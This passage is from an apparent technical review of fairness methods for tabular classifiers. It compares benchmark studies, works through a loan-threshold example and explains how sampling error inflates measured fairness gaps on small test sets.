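| Fairness measure | Combinations with a significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Gap in selection rate | 59% |
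| Gap in TPR | 52% |
| Average of the gaps in TPR and FPR | 50% |
| Gap in overall error rate | 24% |

The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, averaged over the fairness measures. They significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures, and accuracy in 66%.

These figures don't necessarily contradict the small losses that Jones and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues called an effect large if it was at least 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs. On Adult, *FFB* reports a standard deviation of only 0.34 percentage points for the accuracy of an ordinary neural network, so a fall of about 0.3 points would count as "large". On German credit, where the standard deviation was about 2 points, the fall would have to be about 1.6 points. Falls in accuracy can therefore be frequent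 and statistically significant but still small.

Closing a gap is easy if accuracy doesn't matter, so Chen and colleagues also used an existing tool, Fairea, to compare each method with a deliberately crude baseline. Fairea replaces a random share of the ordinary classifier's decisions with the more common label. In the loan example, that label is "repaid", so the replacements are all approvals. The original classifier is right for 78.7% of borrowers and has a selection-rate gap of 0.18. Replacing half its decisions would on average halve the gap to 0.09 and reduce accuracy to 67.7%. A method that narrows the gap to 0.09 has a good trade-off only if its accuracy stays above 67.7%.

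A method can also improve both accuracy and fairness, which Chen and colleagues call win-win, or make both worse, which they call lose-lose. The separate threshold for women in the loan example would be win-win. It narrows the selection-rate gap to 0.10 and raises accuracy slightly to 79.3%, because loans go to five more women who repaid and only three more who defaulted.

In the experiments, 25% of runs were lose-lose. Reweighing was the safest method, with a win-win or good trade-off in 77% of runs and a lose-lose result in 12%. The worst was a post-processing method designed to equalise error rates while keeping scores calibrated, with lose-lose results in 68% of runs for one of its three versions.

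Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the classifier for accuracy and fairness together, had the best trade-off most often, in 30% of scenarios, but it was not the safest method. The disparate impact remover was best in 27% and reweighing in 13%. The best method also varied by dataset. A pre-processing method that alters both features and labels was best in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none on Adult or German credit.

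Choosing by fairness alone would favor yet another method, learning fair representations, which re-encodes each person's data to hide the protected attribute. It improved fairness in 71% of scenarios, more than any other method, but caused a large fall in predictive performance in 89% of scenarios.

The results also depended on the fairness measure. One post-processing method reverses uncertain decisions near the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. When Chen and colleagues tuned it to close the selection-rate gap and judged it by that gap and accuracy, 1.3% of runs were lose-lose. When they judged the same version by the average of the TPR and FPR gaps instead, 22.6% were. Some of the failures in the overall count therefore come from methods that did what they were designed to do but were judged by a different measure.

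Most of the measures tended to move together. Changes in the selection-rate gap were positively correlated with changes in the average of the TPR and FPR gaps in 55 of 56 task-classifier pairs, though Friedler and colleagues had put these two kinds of measure in separate groups. The exception in Chen and colleagues' results was the gap in overall error rates, which often widened when the other gaps narrowed.

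### Testing on more datasets

*FFB* compares seven in-processing methods with an ordinary neural network under one protocol, in 45,079 runs. There is a strong case for a common protocol, because five earlier papers had reported accuracies from about 0.68 to 0.85 on Adult, and three had reported accuracies from 0.69 to 0.78 on German credit. Nine or ten of the benchmark's 14 datasets are of the usual tabular kind, depending on how one counts the COMPAS data. The plots that pool tabular results leave COMPAS out. The remaining datasets consist of photographs of faces, and the task is to predict attributes such as whether the person is smiling.

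Before comparing the methods, the benchmark checks whether each dataset has a fairness gap worth closing. The table shows some of the ordinary network's gaps in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Dataset and attribute | Gap in selection rate | Gap in TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 |
| German credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 |
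| German credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| ACSMobility, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

On German credit, the gaps vary so much between runs that even a method that halves one could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary network on a single split. Some of the census tasks have almost no gap to close. *FFB* advises against using ACSEmployment, ACSPublicCoverage and ACSMobility to test fairness with either sex or race as the sensitive attribute. That advice is too broad for ACSEmployment. Its gaps in selection rate and TPR between men and women are below one point, but its equalized odds measure is 10.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the task could still test a method that aims at equalized odds.

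The best of the seven methods overall penalises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly the predictions depend on the protected attribute. This method did particularly well on tabular data and less well on images. The overall ranking comes from plots that pool the datasets, so the method did not necessarily win on each one.

Adversarial debiasing was the clearest loser. It trains a second network to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to make that prediction harder. A higher fairness setting reliably narrowed the gap for most methods, but adversarial debiasing gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off. During training on tables and images, the fairness measures fluctuated more than accuracy did for every method.

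Simson and colleagues used the most datasets. They combined the 44 datasets in their corpus, FairGround, with different protected attributes, such as sex, race, or both, to get 136 scenarios. On each scenario they ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models. They then subtracted the logistic regression's score from each fairness method's score on the same split.

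Many of these differences were 0.01 or less, which Simson and colleagues take as a sign that the method was ineffective. In some cases there may have been little unfairness to fix. Ten of the 44 datasets are census tasks, and *FFB* found very small selection-rate gaps on three of the five kinds of census task. Where the methods had a noticeable effect, better fairness often came with worse predictions.

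The rankings changed considerably from one scenario to the next. Learning fair representations, adversarial debiasing and a method that searches over many differently weighted models tended to rank well, but none did so consistently. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

Simson and colleagues also show that results on the usual datasets can be misleading. On Adult, COMPAS and German credit, three of the seven methods never had the smallest gap in either equalized odds or selection rate. In the full corpus, each of those three had the smallest equalized odds gap on at least one dataset. However, the paper's printed formula for equalized odds includes only the true positive rate, so those results may be about equal opportunity instead.

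Another of their results suggests that a method's success on one dataset is a poor guide to its success on the next. They built a collection by repeatedly adding the scenario whose pattern of results had the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, with at most one scenario per dataset. The collection reached 22 scenarios before that average stopped being negative. Because the procedure selects for disagreement, it exaggerates how much typical datasets differ. But if methods behaved similarly across datasets, it would have stopped far sooner.

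### Which traits of a dataset matter

If no method wins everywhere, it would help to know in advance which one suits a given dataset. As a first step, Simson and colleagues computed traits of each scenario, such as the number of rows, the share of missing values, the size of each group and the difference in base rates. They also trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to predict the protected attribute, such as sex, from the other columns. Its AUC measures how well those columns predict that attribute.

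They then trained another random forest for each fairness method to predict how much the method would change accuracy or fairness in a scenario, given the scenario's traits. Finally, they looked at which traits most influenced the predictions.

For changes in equalized odds, the predictability of the protected attribute was important for every method. The difference in base rates was important for some methods but hardly mattered for others. For adversarial debiasing, the forest relied more on the proportions of binary and integer columns, which is harder to explain.

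A practitioner can't use these importance scores to choose a method. They show that a trait helps predict the result, but not whether more of it makes a method work better or worse. The 136 scenarios also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because some of the datasets are closely related. The corpus includes four versions of German credit and four of the Portuguese bank's data, and its ten census datasets are five tasks in two sizes each. A trait may look important because it identifies one of these groups of related datasets.

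### Whether one group gains at another's expense

A fairness gap can close because the worse-off group does better, the better-off group does worse, or both. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which happened. Chen and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025, citing earlier work on image and text classifiers in which fairness methods had mostly levelled down, meaning that performance fell for everyone, and most for the better-off group.

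They applied eight methods to the same eight tasks as in the 2022 study, with four classifiers, and recorded each group's rates separately. Across the 256 combinations, the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% and rose in 7%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. True positive rates followed a similar pattern. The table shows average rates for the ordinary classifiers and four of the methods.

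| Method | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | TPR, privileged | TPR, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.348 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| Reweighing | 0.446 | 0.385 | 0.646 | 0.661 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.462 | 0.354 | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.660 | 0.631 |
| Fair-SMOTE (adds synthetic records to balance the groups) | 0.462 | 0.397 | 0.669 | 0.687 |

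If these were loan decisions, reweighing would lead to 43 more refusals per 1,000 applicants in the privileged group and 37 more approvals per 1,000 in the other. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, which is slightly inaccurate because the losses and gains can differ in size. Adversarial debiasing led to 26 fewer approvals per 1,000 in the privileged group and only six more per 1,000 in the other, while equalized odds post-processing led to 24 fewer and 44 more. Still, on tabular data these methods clearly raise approvals for the other group rather than only lowering them for the privileged group.

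Chen and colleagues then tried to avoid the losses by using MirrorFair only for the unprivileged group and keeping the ordinary classifier for everyone else. MirrorFair trains one model on the real data and another on a copy with the protected attribute reversed, then combines the two. The unprivileged group still gained, the privileged group lost nothing, and accuracy was similar to that of MirrorFair applied to everyone. The overall selection rate was about 0.01 higher.

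That extra 0.01 still involves a tradeoff. A lender that can fund only a fixed number of loans can't approve more women without refusing more men. A lender with no such limit may lose money instead. MirrorFair raised the unprivileged group's FPR in 27 of 32 tasks, and on a loan dataset a higher FPR means more loans to people who default. The lender must also know each applicant's group, as with separate thresholds.

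### Language models against conventional methods

Some researchers now use large language models for the same predictions. They turn each row of a table into a short description of a person, add a few labeled examples, and prompt the model to predict the label. Fairness methods for this approach mostly change the examples, for instance by taking equal numbers from each group or by reversing some of the labels. A more elaborate method searches for the set of examples that best balances accuracy and fairness.

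Li and colleagues compared eight such methods with eight conventional ones on six tasks. The conventional methods did 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures on average, and their accuracy was 11% higher. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the size of this advantage is out of date. Stronger models did not overturn the result, but those models may also be out of date by now.

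Li and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on all the training data, because a prompt holds only a few examples while a conventional classifier learns from the whole training set. Fine-tuning improved the results substantially, but the fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any comparison, and they predicted significantly better in only 37.5% of comparisons. For ordinary tables of this kind, the experiments give no reason to prefer a language model on grounds of fairness.

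### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

The studies disagree about the best method partly because they tested different sets of methods. The covariance method did well in both early comparisons, but *FFB*, Simson and colleagues, and the 2022 study by Chen and colleagues all left it out. Only *FFB* tested HSIC. Neither *FFB* nor the comparison on 44 datasets tested reweighing, the safest method in the 2022 study.

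The studies also define success differently. In the 2022 study, the disparate impact remover often had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, including in half of the scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute. In the tests by Simson and colleagues, it was one of the three methods that never had the smallest gap on Adult, COMPAS or German credit. These results are compatible because a method that narrows a gap moderately and preserves accuracy can have a good trade-off without ever having the smallest gap.

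| Subject | Findings repeated across studies | Findings that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | No method came first everywhere (Friedler and colleagues; Chen and colleagues, 2022; Simson and colleagues) | The strongest was the covariance method (Jones and colleagues), Fairway or reweighing (Chen and colleagues, 2022), or HSIC (*FFB*) |
| Cost in accuracy | Narrower gaps often came with worse predictions (Chen and colleagues, 2022; *FFB*; Simson and colleagues) | The loss was usually small (Jones and colleagues), or large relative to the variation between runs (Chen and colleagues, 2022) |
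| Variation between runs | Fairness results varied widely for the same method (Friedler and colleagues; *FFB*) | During training, fairness was less stable than accuracy on tables and images, but not on text (*FFB*) |
| Adversarial debiasing | Its trade-offs were sharp or erratic (*FFB*; Simson and colleagues) | It preserved accuracy better than most methods (Chen and colleagues, 2022) and often ranked well (Simson and colleagues) |
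| Fairness measures | Measures based on TPR and FPR moved together (Friedler and colleagues; Chen and colleagues, 2022; Chen and colleagues, 2025) | Selection-rate measures formed a separate group (Friedler and colleagues) or moved with the others (Chen and colleagues, 2022) |
| Ordinary classifiers | Fairness methods often brought little or no improvement over them (Chen and colleagues, 2022; Simson and colleagues) | They matched fairness methods on fair efficiency but mostly failed the 0.8 mark (both Jones and colleagues) |

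## Do fairness methods beat separate thresholds for each group?

Most of these comparisons test fairness methods against one another or against an ordinary classifier. A stronger baseline is an ordinary classifier with a separate threshold for each group, as in the loan example. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to see whether anything beat this baseline. Nothing they tried achieved a better combination of accuracy and equalized odds than setting separate thresholds on the most accurate model. Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed this kind of post-processing.

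### Two errors in earlier comparisons

The first error that Cruz and Hardt identify is comparing methods that use different underlying models. A researcher might build a new fairness method on boosted trees and compare it with thresholds on a logistic regression. If the new method is more accurate, the boosted trees may be the reason.

The second error is comparing methods that leave fairness gaps of different sizes. Pre-processing and in-processing methods usually leave some of the gap, while researchers usually set thresholds to close it completely, mainly because a simple algorithm exists for exact equality and popular software packages had none for partial equality. Closing the last part of the gap lowers accuracy, so a method that leaves a gap of 0.05 has an advantage over one that leaves none.

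To fix the second error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap r. For every pair of groups a and b, it requires

|TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r and |FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r.

Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds forms a curve. Choosing randomly between two thresholds, with the right probabilities, can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The program picks one point for each group to minimise the expected loss from errors within the fairness limits. This is a linear optimisation problem, which standard software usually solves in seconds.

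### Unprocessing step by step

Unprocessing fixes the first error. Suppose the bank has trained a fairness-aware model that gives each of the 300 borrowers a score from 0 to 1. This is how many it would approve at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Men who repaid (of 120) | Men who defaulted (of 80) | Women who repaid (of 50) | Women who defaulted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 72 | 8 | 36 | 6 |
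| 0.5 | 96 | 20 | 40 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 112 | 32 | 43 | 22 |

At its default threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the fairness-aware model has an accuracy of 77.7% and an equalized odds difference of 0.01. An ordinary model might have an accuracy of 80.7% and a difference of 0.25. Neither model is better on both measures, so these figures alone don't show which one produces the better scores.

Unprocessing drops the fairness requirement and gives each group the threshold that produces the most correct decisions. Of the 28 men who scored between 0.4 and 0.5, 16 repaid, so approving all 28 adds four correct decisions. Of the 11 women who scored between 0.5 and 0.6, only four repaid, so refusing all 11 adds three. The bank can then limit the gap between the groups again and look for the most accurate thresholds within each limit.

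| Stage | Men's threshold | Women's threshold | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.7% | 0.01 |
| Unprocessed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 80.0% | 0.28 |
| Gap of at most 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 79.0% | 0.14 |
| Gap of at most 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.7% | 0.01 |

With only these three thresholds and no lotteries, the model returns to its starting point. Each stage is a point on its Pareto frontier, the set of choices that no other choice beats on both accuracy and fairness.

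The fair comparison is between the two models' unconstrained accuracies, 80.0% and 80.7%. Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model because its scores tend to be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the men who score 0.7 repay, as do about 70% of the women. Cruz and Hardt prove that when scores are calibrated this way, the same threshold is best for every group. In this example the ordinary model has the better scores, so it is the one to post-process. Whether it would then beat 77.7% at a gap of 0.01 has to be tested, and Cruz and Hardt ran such tests on real data.

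### The census experiment

Cruz and Hardt used the five census tasks that Ding and colleagues built, with race as the protected attribute and four groups (White, Black, Asian and other). They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

They combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods. Two were pre-processing methods: learning fair representations, and a correlation remover, which removes linear correlation between the features and race. The other three were in-processing methods. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models on differently weighted data and chooses among them at random for each decision, grid search is a related method, and FairGBM adds fairness constraints to boosted trees. Not every pairing was possible, so there were 20 algorithms, including the four ordinary models on their own. They trained each algorithm 50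 times with different settings, for 1,000 models per task.

They unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then set thresholds on that model for a series of permitted gaps, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with the 1,000 original models on the test split.

| Task | Approximate test cases | Training method behind the most accurate scores |
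|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 320,000 | Ordinary boosted trees |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 220,000 | Ordinary boosted trees |
| ACSTravelTime | 280,000 | Boosted trees with correlation remover |
| ACSEmployment | 460,000 | Boosted trees with correlation remover |
| ACSMobility | 120,000 | Boosted trees with grid search |

On every task, the thresholds matched or beat all 1,000 models within 95% confidence intervals. This was a demanding test because any of the 1,000 models could have beaten them on the test data, while the thresholds were applied to a model chosen beforehand.

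In the right-hand column, however, the best scores on three tasks came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt interpret this as a sign that the method had found more accurate scores. They suggest this is partly because some fairness methods use much more computation. Exponentiated gradient, for example, took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. So fairness methods can still be useful in training, even if thresholds are enough to control the gap afterwards.

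The experiment also leaves out several methods that did well elsewhere, including reweighing, the covariance method and HSIC. The two pre-processing methods it tests did poorly on equalized odds, which is not surprising because learning fair representations aims at demographic parity and the correlation remover aims at features uncorrelated with the protected attribute. The comparisons with exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, the strongest of the five methods, are more informative.

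Theory gives a reason to expect this result. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions from the available features, thresholds on those scores are close to optimal under equalized odds. The proof concerns squared error, and other researchers have constructed counterexamples for other cases. Boosted trees probably come close to the best possible scores on large tabular datasets. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

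### Smaller test sets

With 120,000 or more test cases, chance typically moves an accuracy of 0.80 by about 0.001 or less. With 333 test cases, a third of the German credit dataset, chance would move it by about 0.02. Some of 1,000 competing models would probably land above the threshold frontier by chance on a test set that small, and the wide confidence intervals would make it hard to tell whether a method was better or just lucky.

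Cruz and Hardt left out German credit because of its size, age and coding errors, and COMPAS because of its data problems. Their smallest dataset was MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, with 15,675 test cases. Thresholds again matched or beat every other method, but the confidence intervals were the widest in the study. A match is weaker evidence there because a somewhat better method could go undetected.

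They also repeated the census experiment with only White and Black people. The thresholds did equally well, but there was less unfairness to fix. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model's equalized odds difference fell from 0.38 with four groups to 0.16 with two. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, it was below 0.01 before any fairness treatment, so those two runs provide little evidence about which method is better.

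Very small groups in a test set can distort the measured effect of separate thresholds. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a standard threshold tool in eight evaluations. On COMPAS with six racial groups, thresholds meant to equalise selection rates seemed to widen the gap for logistic regression from 0.545 to 0.714. But the gap was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, and the test split had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Among groups of at least 30 people, the gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

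Narla's tool also chose its thresholds on the same records used to train the model. This works badly for random forests, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. In data on 395 students, thresholds chosen this way widened a random forest's selection-rate gap between the sexes from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.007, although a result that close to zero must be partly luck with so few students. The census experiment avoided this problem by using separate validation data, but a small dataset has few records to spare for validation.

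But post-processing has done well on some smaller datasets. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS, census data from Utah and simulated data. They focused mainly on classifiers trained on artificial records made with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals. Two post-processing methods were often on or near the Pareto frontier. The post-processing method that did worst in the 2022 study by Chen and colleagues differs from these two because it also tries to keep scores calibrated.

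### When the bank cannot use the protected attribute

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, note that the law may prohibit decision rules that depend on the protected attribute, which would rule out separate thresholds. A method that uses the attribute only in training may then be the best one available, even if separate thresholds would perform better.

Wilms and Heitz show that thresholds are still useful as a benchmark. Suppose a bank refuses a woman with a 70% chance of repaying and approves one with a 50% chance. Swapping the two decisions raises expected repayments without changing the share of women approved. After all such swaps, the bank approves every woman above some probability of repaying, and the same argument applies to men. If the probabilities are right, no other way of building the classifier can do better on profit and demographic parity together. A court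 or regulator can therefore estimate how much less unequal a lender's decisions could have been at the same profit.

Removing the group attribute may not prevent group-specific treatment, because other features can stand in for it. Wilms and Heitz describe an in-processing method that applied different thresholds to two groups without access to the attribute.

Whether separate thresholds are the best rule depends on the definition of fairness. If the bank must equalise the share of approved applicants who repay, it may do best by approving the applicants in one group who are least likely to repay, a result that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also describes. Approving everyone above a threshold would then be suboptimal, though few people would call the alternative fair.

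### Scores, overlapping groups and biased labels

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's threshold program, and found that the type of output can reverse the methods' ranking. They measured unfairness as the largest relative difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. In the original loan example, the bank approves 52% of all applicants and 40% of women, so the unfairness is 1 − 0.40/0.52 = 0.23.

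Their main results come from ACSPublicCoverage, averaged over five random splits. Separate thresholds did very well for yes-or-no decisions. When the groups were combinations of sex, age and race and the permitted violation in selection rates was 0.50, only two methods stayed within that limit. Separate thresholds had an accuracy of 78.3% and exponentiated gradient 72.3%, compared with 78.8% for an untreated neural network.

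When Defrance and colleagues judged scores instead, the untreated network had an AUC of 0.812, while separate thresholds reached about 0.70 at most, even under the loosest limits. One in-processing method kept an AUC of 0.812 at every limit. Much of the drop for thresholds probably comes from using AUC to judge yes-or-no outputs. A yes-or-no output discards the ranking within each class, and its AUC is the average of the TPR and 1 minus the FPR. Thresholds leave the model's original scores unchanged, so the scores are no less accurate but also no fairer. If a loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision, a method that changes the scores may be the better choice.

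Defrance and colleagues also varied how they defined the groups, using two broad groups, combinations such as Black women, or each attribute separately (sex, then age, then race). Only two of the ten methods can directly target several attributes separately, and the threshold program is not one of them. It still had the best accuracy under the strictest limit on selection rates, at 77.5%, while exponentiated gradient, the only other method to meet that limit, fell to 49.6%. Violations were larger for combinations than for separate attributes, because gaps between combinations can average out when each attribute is measured separately.

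Biased labels, like the arrests in COMPAS, can also distort the comparison, because thresholds chosen to agree with them reproduce some of their bias. Defrance and colleagues studied this with a dataset of 856 students that has two sets of labels: people's guesses about who would succeed, and who actually did. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models matched the guesses less accurately but predicted the real outcomes more accurately. Methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the outcomes. The dataset is small, so this ranking is uncertain, but the result shows why a method that does best on recorded labels may not do best on real outcomes.

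### Fair tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. Developers train them on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Given labelled rows from a new dataset, a model can then predict the labels of other rows without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairTFM, a version that includes fairness in the original training.

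During training, a random column in each artificial table served as the protected attribute, and the network learned to hide it, as in adversarial debiasing. A setting λ controls how strongly the network does so. At prediction time, the model is given the attribute for the labelled examples but not for the people whose outcomes it predicts, which is an advantage over group thresholds.

The main evaluation covered 120 tasks, one for each combination of the five census problems, three protected attributes and eight states. Each task had about 3,500 to 12,000 rows, with a fifth held back for testing, so the test sets had roughly 700 to 2,400 people. Another 12 tasks came from six other datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit. Kenfack and colleagues averaged all results over three random seeds. The table shows averages for the 120 census tasks.

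| Model | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, an ordinary foundation model | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

FairTFM clearly narrows the gaps, but Kenfack and colleagues did not compare it with group thresholds. They compared it with ordinary models, an earlier foundation model trained for a causal notion of fairness, exponentiated gradient, the correlation remover and learning fair representations. On the 12 other tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had an AUC of 0.803, against about 0.70 for exponentiated gradient, but exponentiated gradient makes randomised decisions, which put it at the same disadvantage on AUC as thresholds in *ABCFair*. Exponentiated gradient was more accurate (0.777 against 0.752) but had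 a larger selection-rate gap (0.062 against 0.049).

Cruz and Hardt's work suggests setting group thresholds on TabPFNv2.5, but that comparison is missing. TabPFNv2.5's accuracy is 0.041 higher than FairTFM's at λ = 0.7, so thresholds would do better than FairTFM if they could bring TabPFNv2.5's equalized odds difference down to 0.098 while lowering its accuracy by less than 0.041. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author, tested only pre-processing methods and left post-processing for later work. The comparison would be easy to run, since setting thresholds requires only the model's scores and some labelled validation data.

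## How far can a fairness gap move by chance on a small test set?

Suppose the bank in the loan example tests the same classifier on another 300 borrowers from the same population. The measured fairness gap changes because the test includes different people. Retraining the classifier would change the gap further. On test sets as small as some in the comparisons, the choice of test cases alone can create or hide a gap of ten percentage points.

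### The standard error of a gap

Start with a single rate. If a classifier approves a share p of all women who would repay, the number it approves in a random sample of n such women follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The approved share then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The men in the test set are different people, so their error is independent of the women's. The variance of a difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of that sum:

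SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for selection rates and shows how to get standard errors for other measures based on the confusion matrix. When the cells are large enough, about 95% of measured gaps lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap.

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the cells, which can be much smaller than the test set. For selection rates, the women's cell contains all the women in the test set. For TPRs, it contains only the women who repaid. The TPR gap of 0.10 in the loan example comes from 50 women and 120 men, so its standard error is 0.074 and its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25. Those 300 borrowers can't show whether the classifier really favours men who repay over women who repay. Testing more men would help very little, because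 the standard error can't fall below the 0.065 contributed by the women's cell.

The formula breaks down in tiny cells, particularly when the measured rate is 0 or 1. If everyone in a group gets the same prediction, the estimated variance is zero, however small the group is. In one test on Adult, Ferrara and colleagues had a group of only two people, and the formula gave a 95% interval from −0.204 to −0.192 for the gap in selection rate. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test cases, gave the same implausibly narrow interval. A Bayesian method with a flat prior gave −0.190 to 0.488, which is much more believable for two people.

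### A test split of German credit

In the German credit file, 310 borrowers have the code that researchers usually read as female. Of these, 201 have good credit, as do 499 of the other 690 borrowers. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) gives the same counts. A 30% test split therefore has about 60 women and 150 men with good credit, and about 33 women and 57 men with bad credit.

We assume the classifier has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.45 for both sexes. Its accuracy would be 0.76, about the same as that of the boosted trees Ferrara and colleagues trained on this dataset. The true gaps are zero, so any gap in the test results is due to chance. The table also shows a 30% split of Adult with the same assumed rates, to isolate the effect of test set size.

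| Test split | Rate | Women in cell | Men in cell | Standard error of gap | 95% margin | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | TPR | 60 | 150 | 0.055 | ±0.11 | 0.15 |
| German credit | FPR | 33 | 57 | 0.109 | ±0.21 | 0.30 |
| Adult | TPR | 531 | 2,975 | 0.017 | ±0.03 | 0.05 |
| Adult | FPR | 4,327 | 6,820 | 0.010 | ±0.02 | 0.03 |

A measured gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of test sets to give such a result, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so the minimum detectable gap is 2.80 standard errors.

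For German credit, 0.15 is slightly too low, because it assumes that the standard error stays the same when there is a real gap. If the women's TPR is below 0.85, it is closer to one half and so varies more. The minimum detectable gap is then about 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the test. A true gap of 0.05 in favour of men would be significant in only about one test set in seven. In about one in five, women would appear to have the higher TPR.

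The Adult split has 49 times as many people as the German credit split, but the standard error of its TPR gap is only about three times smaller, because only 531 of its 14,653 people are women with high incomes. If every cell were 49 times as large, the standard error would be seven times smaller. Adult's cells for the FPR gap are larger than German credit's by a much greater factor, and the standard error of that gap is 11 times smaller.

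These calculations take German credit's unreliable sex codes at face value, as *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still does. A larger test set with the same codes would reduce the sampling error but not the miscoding.

### Absolute gaps are too large on average

Many comparisons report absolute gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in the average. If the true gap is zero and the error is roughly normal, the average absolute gap is about 0.80 standard errors (√(2/π)). On German credit, a classifier with exactly equal TPRs would therefore have an average reported TPR gap of 0.04, however many test sets the researchers averaged over. The ordinary network in *FFB* had an average TPR gap of 0.027 between the sexes on that dataset, which is no evidence of a real difference.

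The equalized odds difference is worse because it takes the larger of two absolute gaps. The TPR and FPR come from different people, so their errors are independent, and if both true gaps are zero the average works out as

0.80 × √(SE²_TPR + SE²_FPR) = 0.80 × √(0.055² + 0.109²) ≈ 0.10.

A classifier whose underlying error rates are equal across groups would thus have an average equalized odds difference of about 0.10 on this split. A study that sets 0.10 as the limit for acceptable unfairness would reject that classifier on many of its test sets.

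The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. With a standard error of 0.055, the absolute value of the measured TPR gap averages about 0.06 when the true gap is 0.05, and almost exactly 0.15 when the true gap is 0.15. The bias can therefore make a fairness method look less effective than it is. If a method reduces the true gap from 0.05 to zero, the average measured gap falls only from about 0.06 to 0.04.

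### The largest gap among many groups

When there are more than two groups, researchers often report the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined this measure and five others that summarise differences among groups, including the variance of the rates and their average distance from the mean. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

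The table below shows how large an accuracy gap chance alone can produce in a simple case. The classifier is right for exactly 80% of people in every group, so the true gap is always zero. The averages use a normal approximation.

| Number of groups | People in each group | Average difference between highest and lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.06 |
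| 50 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.28 |

As the number of groups rises, each group gets smaller, so its rate varies more, and there are more rates to pick the extremes from. Lum and colleagues warn that this can distort comparisons between attributes. A text classifier could seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if the true differences were the same.

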